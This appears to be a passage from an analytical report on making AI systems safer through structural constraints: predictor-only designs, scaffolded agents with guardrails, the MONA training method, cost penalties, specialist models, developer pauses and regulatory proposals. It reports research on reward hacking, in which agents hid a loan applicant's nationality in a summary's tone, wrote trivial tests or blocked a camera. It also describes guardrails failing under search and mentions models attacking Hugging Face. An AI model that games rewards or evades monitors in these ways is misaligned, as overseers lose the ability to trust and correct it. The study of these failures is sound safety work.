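Restricting a predictor's output to a probability doesn't limit its abilities much. Bengio and colleagues point out that a good predictor could in principle reproduce the next-token probabilities of a language model. Someone could describe a malicious program, give the predictor the first few tokens and ask for the probability that the next token is in the first half of the vocabulary. Repeatedly halving the remaining candidates picks one token out of 100,000 in about 17 questions, so a user could get a 300-token program in about 5,100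 questions, even though the predictor only estimates probabilities.

Suppose the translation service used a predictor to judge which of several draft translations was most faithful. If LawZero's argument holds, the owner has good reason to believe the predictor won't favour a mistranslated clause to serve some aim of its own. But the same predictor could judge which of several draft programs was most likely to erase a computer's files. To support the claim that the service can't write malicious code, the owner would need another constraint, such as limits on which questions the scaffold can send to the predictor.

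### Turning a predictor into an agent

A short loop of ordinary code is enough to turn a predictor into an agent:

1. Propose some possible actions.
2. Ask the predictor how likely each one is to achieve the goal safely.
3. Carry out the action with the highest probability.
4. Add the result to the context and start again.

If $G$ is the goal, $S$ the safety condition and $c$ the context, the loop chooses

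$$a^* = \arg\max_a \, Q(G \wedge S \mid c, \operatorname{do}(a)),$$

where $\operatorname{do}(a)$ means that the system takes action $a$. This is Karnofsky's agent, with the predictor doing the calculation. The system now pursues a goal even though the predictor still has none.

Bengio regards this as an advantage because users want agents for their cost and convenience, and because the goal is written in code that people can read. He told Wiblin in their interview that similar mathematics could give such an agent the same kind of safety guarantees. As of July, LawZero still described agents as a current research direction, outside the published argument.

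The guardrail is meant to stop the loop from taking harmful actions. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes installing a software patch. The predictor would estimate the probability that the patch causes an outage or opens a security hole, and the scaffold would block the patch if the risk was too high. Blocking isn't always safe, since the unpatched software may also have a security hole. An agent therefore needs a cautious fallback action, whereas a question-answering system can usually withhold its answer.

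Search is much more likely than ordinary questions to expose the guardrail's errors. If the guardrail wrongly approves one in 10,000 harmful actions and the loop considers 10,000 of them, the chance that at least one passes is about 63%, assuming the errors are independent. The loop may then choose that action because the predictor has overrated it. Bengio argues that using one model as both agent and guardrail avoids a contest in which the agent learns to fool its monitor. Even without that contest, an error that makes a harmful action look safe may also make it look useful for reaching the goal, and searching through enough actions will find such errors without any intent to deceive. Bengio and colleagues write that a definition of harm able to withstand such optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself.

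Anyone who controls the code can also remove the guardrail. The predictor's lack of goals then offers no protection, because the goal comes from the loop.

### Training that doesn't reward multi-step strategies

Developers who want an agent can also change how they train it. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) studies reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward by doing something its designers wouldn't want. It focuses on hacks that take several steps, because people may not recognise the plan from any single step.

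Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose each action for its own reward and everything that follows. At step $i$, the agent learns to maximise the expected value of

$$r_i + \gamma r_{i+1} + \gamma^2 r_{i+2} + \cdots,$$

where $r_i$ is the reward at step $i$ and $\gamma$ is a discount between 0 and 1. MONA, which stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, replaces this with

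$$r_i^{I} + r_i^{A}.$$

Here $r_i^{I}$ is the immediate reward, and $r_i^{A}$ is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The overseer makes this judgement without seeing what the action leads to. The agent can still learn long plans, but only from steps whose value the overseer can foresee.

Farquhar and colleagues tested this on three tasks designed to encourage cheating. The first two used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, and had two steps each. The third was a simple grid game.

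| Task | What ordinary training taught | Result with MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a program, then write the program | Write correct but very easy tests, then a poor program that passes them | Lower measured reward, but better programs on separate tests |
| Summarise a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide from the summary | Hide the nationality in the tone of the summary | Decisions that didn't depend on nationality |
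| Push one box into a hole watched by a camera | Block the camera with one box, then push both into the hole | Push in one box |

In the loan task, the applicant's nationality always matched the right decision, while the sign of their cash flow matched it only 70% of the time, so a model could score higher by using nationality. After ordinary training, the model described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers changed only the nationality, the ordinarily trained model's score fell sharply, while the score of the model trained with MONA stayed about the same.

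The experiment is less clear evidence that models learn to evade monitoring. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the model still hid it. They think the model was already inclined not to mention nationality. The programming task was also somewhat artificial, since they first told the model to behave like a bad programmer so that training had something to improve.

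The overseer's approval must not depend on outcomes. When a frozen copy of the model made the loan decision and the approval was based on the result, the hidden signals returned. Consequence-invariance is a similar requirement for a predictor, but it excludes all feedback from outcomes.

MONA doesn't prevent cheating within one step. In the programming task, the agent could still write a program that recognises the tests and prints the expected answers. A theorem in *MONA* shows that the agent has no incentive to influence later states or rewards, but the agent still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the current action. The method can also rule out good strategies. In 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that top players at first thought was a blunder. An overseer would probably have disapproved of the move, so MONA would probably not have taught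 it. For now, Farquhar and colleagues recommend better monitoring instead of MONA, which they present as preparation for much more capable systems.

MONA makes an agent somewhat more predictable by limiting which strategies the agent learns from this stage of training. It doesn't give an upper bound on capability, because the underlying model may have learned how to cheat during pre-training, and someone else could train it further with ordinary rewards.

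### Doubts about rigour and timing

Critics of Scientist AI, as Wiblin summarises them, doubt that it would be as technically sound in practice as in theory, and think it may arrive too late to matter. Bengio responded to the first doubt by promising a paper that would state the conditions so that others could check them. The paper came out in July and states them clearly. But the critics were partly right, because the proof is simple and the difficult claims, that dangerous predictors are rare and that contextualisation is accurate, have only informal support.

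Asked about timing, Bengio said the design can reuse much of current practice, including transformers, the usual training algorithm and most of the same data. A predictor could also serve as a guardrail for other companies' agents before anyone builds an agent from it. But LawZero had raised only about $35 million, and a frontier-scale model would cost billions. Bengio expected engineering to take up most of the next year or two. Frontier models are improving quickly, so a guardrail designed for today's agents may have to monitor far stronger ones by the time it is ready.

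Wiblin also asked why AI companies weren't investing in the design if, as Bengio believes, it could be more capable than current models. Bengio said the companies didn't yet understand it, partly because the mathematics was unpublished, and competition kept them focused on small improvements to their existing models. This reasonably explains their caution, but it isn't evidence that the predictor would perform better. The planned comparison between small models would provide some evidence on that question.

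Bengio replies more generally that the stakes are too high to rely on one approach, and that even a 1% chance of catastrophe justifies trying others. That is a good reason to fund the research, but deciding whether to trust a particular predictor requires evidence about that predictor.

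## What the constraints cost in performance, time and money

A designer who can prove a limit still has to persuade someone to pay for it. A constraint may make the same result more expensive, or it may put some results out of reach at any price. Let $K(s)$ be the cost of doing a task to standard $s$ without the constraint, and $K'(s)$ the cost with it. A higher price means that

$$K'(s) = c\,K(s)$$

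for some $c$ above 1. A ceiling means that $K'(s)$ is infinite for every $s$ above some level.

Suppose the translation service handles 10,000 documents a month with a general model, at 10 cents each. Its owner is considering a specialist model that costs 30 cents a document and was never trained to read code. About 2% of the documents contain code, and a human translator charges $50 for each of those.

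| Monthly cost | General model | Specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Documents the model translates | $1,000 | $2,940 |
| Documents a person translates | $0 | $10,000 |
| Total | $1,000 | $12,940 |

Tripling the price per document adds about $2,000, while the ceiling adds $10,000. Buying more computation for the specialist won't reduce that $10,000. The owner can only pay a person, turn those customers away or relax the limit. Restrictions on tools often create ceilings too, as with the office tasks that agents with fixed plans couldn't complete.

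### Converting a higher cost into a delay

AI gets cheaper so quickly that a higher price is partly a matter of waiting. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. If a constrained design costs $c$ times as much, its cost falls to today's unconstrained cost after $\Delta$ years, where

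$$c \times 13^{-\Delta} = 1, \qquad \Delta = \frac{\ln c}{\ln 13}.$$

A threefold penalty therefore causes a delay of about five months, and a tenfold penalty causes a delay of about eleven. Small overheads cause little delay. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computation as the work it monitors, which is a delay of 26 days by the same formula.

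The formula covers only the cost of running a system. Developers pay extra training costs once and can spread them over every use, and some, such as filtering training data, are low. The greater danger with narrow training is that the model never learns its task, and training it for longer is not guaranteed to fix that.

The result depends heavily on how fast costs fall. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates from about threefold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the test and level of performance.

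| Yearly fall in cost | What the estimate covers | Delay from a threefold penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 3.23-fold | AIME 2024, a mathematics competition | 11 months |
| 10-fold | The slow end of an earlier Epoch AI range | 6 months |
| 13-fold | Epoch AI's 2026 estimate | 5 months |
| 24.5-fold | MATH 500, an easier mathematics test | 4 months |
| 1,000-fold | The fast end of the earlier range | 2 months |

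The calculation also assumes that the constrained design gets cheaper as fast as the unconstrained one. This is reasonable if the savings come from better chips, which both can use, but not if they come from something the constraint forbids, such as training on broader data. If the constrained design's cost falls only sixfold a year, a threefold penalty starts as a lag of seven months and grows to about 18 months within two years.

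The value of $c$ probably also differs between easy and hard tasks. A specialist may match a general model on ordinary leases, cost three times as much on patents, and fail on poetry however much the owner spends. The owner should therefore measure $c$ at the standard of work that customers need, not at the average.

The lag caused by limiting a model's size can be measured directly. According to Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less on several measures. A developer who kept to that size would give up about a year of progress on those measures. The short lag also suggests that a limit on size would not contain a capability for long, since small models can do what today's large ones do about a year later.

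### Specialists against general models

OpenAI has compared a hand-built system with a more general one in competitive programming. For the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, its engineers trained the o1 model further on programming and wrote a strategy by hand. Ordinary code split each problem into subtasks, collected 10,000 candidate programs for each, grouped the programs that gave the same outputs and chose 50 to submit. This system, o1-ioi, scored 213 points out of 600, about the middle of the human contestants' ranking. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it would have scored 362, just enough for a gold medal.

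OpenAI's 2025 paper *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* reports that o3, the next general model, scored 396 on the same problems with 50 submissions and without the hand-written strategy. On the contest site Codeforces, o1-ioi was rated 2,214 and o3 2,724. Under the Elo formula, that 510-point lead gives o3 an expected score of 0.95 against o1-ioi. During training, o3 also learned its own checking strategy, which was to write a slow, simple program and compare that program's answers with those of the fast one.

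This contest is weaker evidence against constraints than it looks, because o1-ioi wasn't a limited system. It had all of o1's general abilities, some extra training, and structure that people had added by hand to raise performance. o3, which beat it, had more reinforcement learning, so a specialist made from o3 might have done better still. But the result should worry anyone who hopes that a hand-designed structure will improve performance enough to justify itself, because a few months of general progress overtook this one.

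In mathematics, too, a general model outscored specialised systems. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, Google DeepMind used two specialised systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2. People first translated the problems into formal language, and the systems took up to three days on some of them. They solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of gold. In 2025, a version of DeepMind's general Gemini model worked from the problems in English, within the contest's time limit, and scored 35, enough for gold.

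AlphaProof had an advantage that the scores don't reflect. It wrote its proofs in Lean, so a computer could check each one, whereas human graders had to read Gemini's. Gemini scored seven points higher, but DeepMind lost the automatic guarantee that the proofs were correct. That loss was temporary, because general models now write long Lean proofs themselves, including OpenAI's on fluid motion.

The evidence on whether general models can replace specialised ones in protein design is mixed. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general models could design new proteins through reasoning and code, which specialised biology models usually do. In laboratory tests, proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed evidence of binding across five targets. About 11% of the designs worked, according to UA.News. But specialised models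 had helped supply the sequences and choose the candidates, so the general model hadn't replaced them.

A specialized model is clearly ahead in hurricane forecasting. In September, the hurricane expert Michael Lowry reported in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* that Google DeepMind's model had predicted the paths of the 2026 season's storms better than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts, by up to 30% five days ahead. The model learned from decades of atmospheric measurements and the records of thousands of past storms. Like the weather model whose owner could rule out malicious code, it takes in numbers and returns numbers. The narrow design seems to sacrifice nothing here, because the measurements contain the knowledge that matters and training on the rest of the web would add little.

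General models improve fastest on tasks that depend on general reasoning, have plenty of written material, and have answers that a computer or a grader can check. Programming and olympiad mathematics meet all three conditions. Translation is a mixed case. A system can learn most of it from a large collection of paired documents, but it may need to know some law to avoid the last few mistakes in a contract.

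Specialised models can also be cheaper to run. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*, a 2025 position paper by Peter Belcak and colleagues at Nvidia, argues that most of an agent's calls to a language model are repetitive and narrow, such as turning a request into a fixed format. They estimate that a model with 7 billion weights costs a tenth to a thirtieth as much to run as one with 70 to 175 billion. After looking at three open-source agents, they estimated that small specialised models could take over 40% to 70% of the calls.

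If small models handled 60% of equally expensive calls at a tenth of the cost, the total would fall to

$$0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.1 = 0.46$$

of what it was. In the delay formula, this puts the mixed system nearly four months ahead. The saving can never exceed 60%, though, however cheap the small models become, because the large model still does the hard calls. The shares are also estimates from reading the agents' designs, and not results from systems that someone rebuilt and tested. And a small model that is good at filling in forms may still be able to program a little, so its low price is no evidence of a limit.

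### Gwern's argument that tools lose to agents

Limiting a system's actions may be a greater disadvantage than limiting its knowledge, judging by an argument that the independent writer Gwern Branwen made in 2016 in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Karnofsky had hoped that people would be content with tools that only recommend actions. Gwern replied that agents would beat such tools commercially and would also become more intelligent.

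A tool that only gives advice is too slow for some businesses, because a person has to read the advice and then act on it. In share trading, for example, the opportunity has gone by then.

Gwern's case for greater intelligence begins with learning. An agent can choose which observations to make, while a tool learns from whatever data it receives. Suppose a system has to find the temperature, somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees, at which a material melts. An agent that chooses each test can halve the remaining range every time, so it gets within a degree after

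$$\log_2 1000 \approx 10$$

tests. A system that receives results for random temperatures needs something like a thousand.

Gwern applies the same reasoning to computation. A system that has learned to choose well which possibilities to examine, how long to think and when to stop performs better on the same hardware. Training methods that teach a system to act in the world can also teach it to make these internal choices.

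Ten years later, the argument about speed has held up, with one qualification. Suppose an agent takes 200 steps of five seconds each, or about 17 minutes. If a person needs 30 seconds to approve each step, the job takes nearly two hours, or seven times as long. Few customers would accept that. But if the agent asks only before the five steps that it can't undo, approval adds two and a half minutes. The time added by keeping a person involved therefore depends mostly on whether a designer can tell in advance which steps are dangerous.

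Gwern was partly right about learning. GPT-6 Astra did much better on ARC-AGI-3 when its software let it build on its earlier reasoning. But most agents in use don't learn by changing their weights. A service trained on centrally collected experience can also benefit from other systems' exploration without doing any itself.

Of Gwern's arguments, the one about computation has the most support so far. Models that reason at length before answering have learned which lines of thought to pursue, and o3's checking of its own programs replaced a strategy that engineers had written by hand. But a model can choose its own computations without access to the outside world. It could spend a week choosing its own steps in a proof and still be unable to take any action except returning the proof. The argument is therefore much stronger against tight limits on computation than against limits on tools.

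Gwern's comparison also leaves out the expense and delay that follow when agents go wrong. After its models attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed the affected work job by job. It writes that meeting its new security standards "has incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". Two months later, the company held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Persistence at completing tasks is much of what makes an agent worth buying. Astra had become more persistent, and OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour, Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*.

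These costs haven't reversed the trend. *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Bengio as saying that agents are where companies "can make the fast buck". Bengio also called the pressure to automate work "irresistible". Gwern's forecast about the market was right. Anyone who wants limited systems to compete has to change what the alternatives cost.

### Liability and customers who need assurance

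One way to do that is to make developers pay for accidents. Suppose a constraint adds $2 million a year to a developer's costs and lowers the yearly chance of a $1 billion accident from 1% to 0.1%. Expected damage falls by $9 million, so the constraint is well worth having. But the developer gains from it only if

$$\lambda\,(p - p')\,D > \text{extra cost},$$

where $D$ is the damage, $p$ and $p'$ are the chances of an accident without and with the constraint, and $\lambda$ is the share of the damage that the developer expects to pay. In this example $\lambda$ has to exceed 22%. A company with assets of $100 million can't pay more than 10%, whatever a court orders, so for very large accidents liability works only if the developer is rich or has to carry insurance.

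Whether developers benefit financially from limiting their models also depends on the type of liability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that companies should be held responsible for harm "when they fail to exercise reasonable care". Under such a rule, a developer who tests a general model carefully may owe nothing when it causes harm, in which case building a limited model would not reduce the developer's liability. Under strict liability, the developer pays regardless of fault, so any reduction in the chance of an accident lowers its expected costs. A fault-based rule could give developers the same incentive only if courts came to regard structural limits as part of reasonable care.

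Amodei wants regulation in addition to liability, and opposes any law that would shield a company from lawsuits because it had complied with regulations. Mowshowitz, who often criticises Anthropic, agrees that liability alone isn't enough. The arithmetic supports this view, since $\lambda$ is smallest for the largest accidents.

A customer's demand for evidence can also affect which service is cheaper. If a bank needs evidence that a translation service won't produce malicious code, the owner of a service built on a general model has to pay for tests. Showing that fewer than one in 10,000 attempts to get such code succeed would take 30,000 attempts, all of them failures. At $5 each, they would cost $150,000, and the owner has to repeat them whenever the underlying model changes. With six new versions a year, the bill is $900,000. The owner of a specialist model can search its training data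 and run fewer tests, if the bank accepts the search as evidence. For such a customer, a specialist service that costs three times as much to run may be cheaper overall.

### What developers have given up voluntarily

In the second half of 2026, leading developers began to accept delays for safety, which gives some idea of how much they will give up for it. The headlines about "pauses" refer to several different decisions.

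OpenAI first halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. In August its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. 凤凰网's *AI越强，OpenAI和Anthropic为什么反而想踩刹车？* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives OpenAI's figures for the week after it restricted Astra-class models. The company's allocation of graphics processors to those models fell by 59.2%, while its allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop. If those two groups account for all the processors, Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of them, and total use fell by only about 2%. The restrictions therefore mainly delayed one line of models, and other research benefited from the freed processors.

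*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued in September that developers had to improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on one Saturday. Altman expected the change to have drawbacks but thought it would be worthwhile, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026). Later in September, OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models and told the press it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". It had released GPT-6.2 Astra by November.

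In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic then delayed the pre-training of its next model "by at least six weeks, from November to January", mainly to improve the security of the weights and the quality of the model's alignment. No incident had prompted the delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage, though its title suggests a broader pause. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) also describes a delay to one model. Amodei's essay calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

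Amodei considers six weeks very substantial, because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Inverting the delay formula gives $c = 13^{\Delta}$, which converts each of these periods into a cost penalty.

| Period | Length | Equivalent cost penalty |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's halt to reinforcement learning | 2 weeks | 1.1 times |
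| Anthropic's delay | 6 weeks | 1.3 times |
| Gap between American developers, taken as three months | 3 months | 1.9 times |
| Lead over Chinese models | 6–12 months | 3.6–13 times |

The comparison is rough, since a lead measures who reaches a capability first and the formula measures when it becomes cheap. It still suggests how large a cost increase a company could accept. A developer acting alone could accept a constraint that raised its costs by a third and give up about as much as Anthropic already has. A constraint that tripled its costs would probably put it behind its American rivals. If all the American developers accepted that constraint, they might still keep their lead over China.

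The companies spent these delays on monitoring, security and alignment, and then carried on with general models. None of the delays limited the models' capabilities.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as Amodei's second essay, comes closer to proposing a limit. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title, quotes its call for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". The proposal would also require developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. Downes thinks this amounts to having no limits, which would be true if developers could move the limit whenever they chose.

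OpenAI refers to perplexity as a way to measure such progress. Perplexity is

$$e^{L},$$

where $L$ is the average loss per token. Because developers can forecast the loss, a threshold on perplexity could take effect before a model exists. But it would share the loss's weakness as a guide to particular abilities, and it would take no account of added tools or longer reasoning.

### Rules that bind every developer

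Voluntary restraint lasts only as long as rivals cooperate. The Rundown AI points out that OpenAI's safety framework lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protections. According to Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, Amodei wants an exemption from American antitrust law so that companies can legally agree on a pace of development. Six developers signed a safety pact at the White House in late September, but Linford (2026), in *Anthropic slows its next AI as calls to pace AI converge*, notes that it requires no outside audits and sets no penalties.

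Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry set its own pace, especially when the company proposing it is ahead of its competitors and preparing to go public. Karpf also argues more generally that regulation changes which uses of a technology are profitable. This is the main advantage of a binding rule for a constrained design. Tripled costs would ruin one company if its four competitors didn't face them too, but if all five do, none loses customers to the others.

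Three proposals go further than the companies and would make some limits on capability compulsory.

*A Narrow Path*, which the campaign group ControlAI published in 2024, aims to prevent superintelligence for 20 years. It would forbid AI systems that improve other AI systems, systems that can break out of their surroundings, and "unbounded" AI. For each capability of concern, a developer would have to justify in advance why the system won't have it. This rule comes closest to requiring structural limits, and today's general models would have great difficulty meeting it.

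Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, published *Keep the Future Human* in 2025. It proposes the strictest rules for systems that are all three of highly autonomous, highly general and highly intelligent. Their developers would need approval before training and would face strict liability. Developers of systems with only one or two of these properties would have lighter duties. The proposal would also ban models that take more than $10^{27}$ operations to train, or run at more than $10^{20}$ operations a second, until governments agreed to raise the caps.

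Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with a listed "precursor" trait, pause advanced AI development, and set up a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. The bill hasn't become law. The magazine Reason argued in November that it would criminalise AI that people already use. Casar has since made a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress.

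| Proposal | What a developer would have to do | Effect on the translation service |
|---|---|---|
| *A Narrow Path* | Justify in advance why each dangerous capability will be absent | A narrow specialist could qualify, but a service on a general model probably couldn't |
| *Keep the Future Human* | Avoid combining autonomy, generality and intelligence, and stay under the caps | A general model without autonomy would need a safety case, and a specialist much less |
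| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Build nothing with a listed trait | Depends on whether the underlying model has one |
| Amodei's principles | Assess risks, admit auditors and evaluators, and slow down when required | No limit on what the underlying model can do |

The table includes Amodei's principles for comparison. They rely mostly on tests and inspection. The exception is a speed limit on using AI to improve AI. According to Linford, it would begin as a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build its successors. The limit would restrict how a developer uses the model without changing its abilities.

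Aguirre's caps are the easiest of these rules to check, because inspectors can count chips and measure electricity without understanding a neural network. But the capability a cap allows rises as training methods improve and developers get more out of the same $10^{27}$ operations, just as a consumer graphics card can now run models that match last year's best. Regulators would have to lower the cap regularly to hold capability at the same limit.

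The rule in *A Narrow Path* rightly targets a system's capabilities, but someone has to judge whether each justification is good enough. If regulators accept 300 failed tests as a justification, the rule will change very little. If they accept only arguments from a system's design, most developers will have to give up general models for the uses the rule covers, and customers will pay for every document that the specialist models can't handle.
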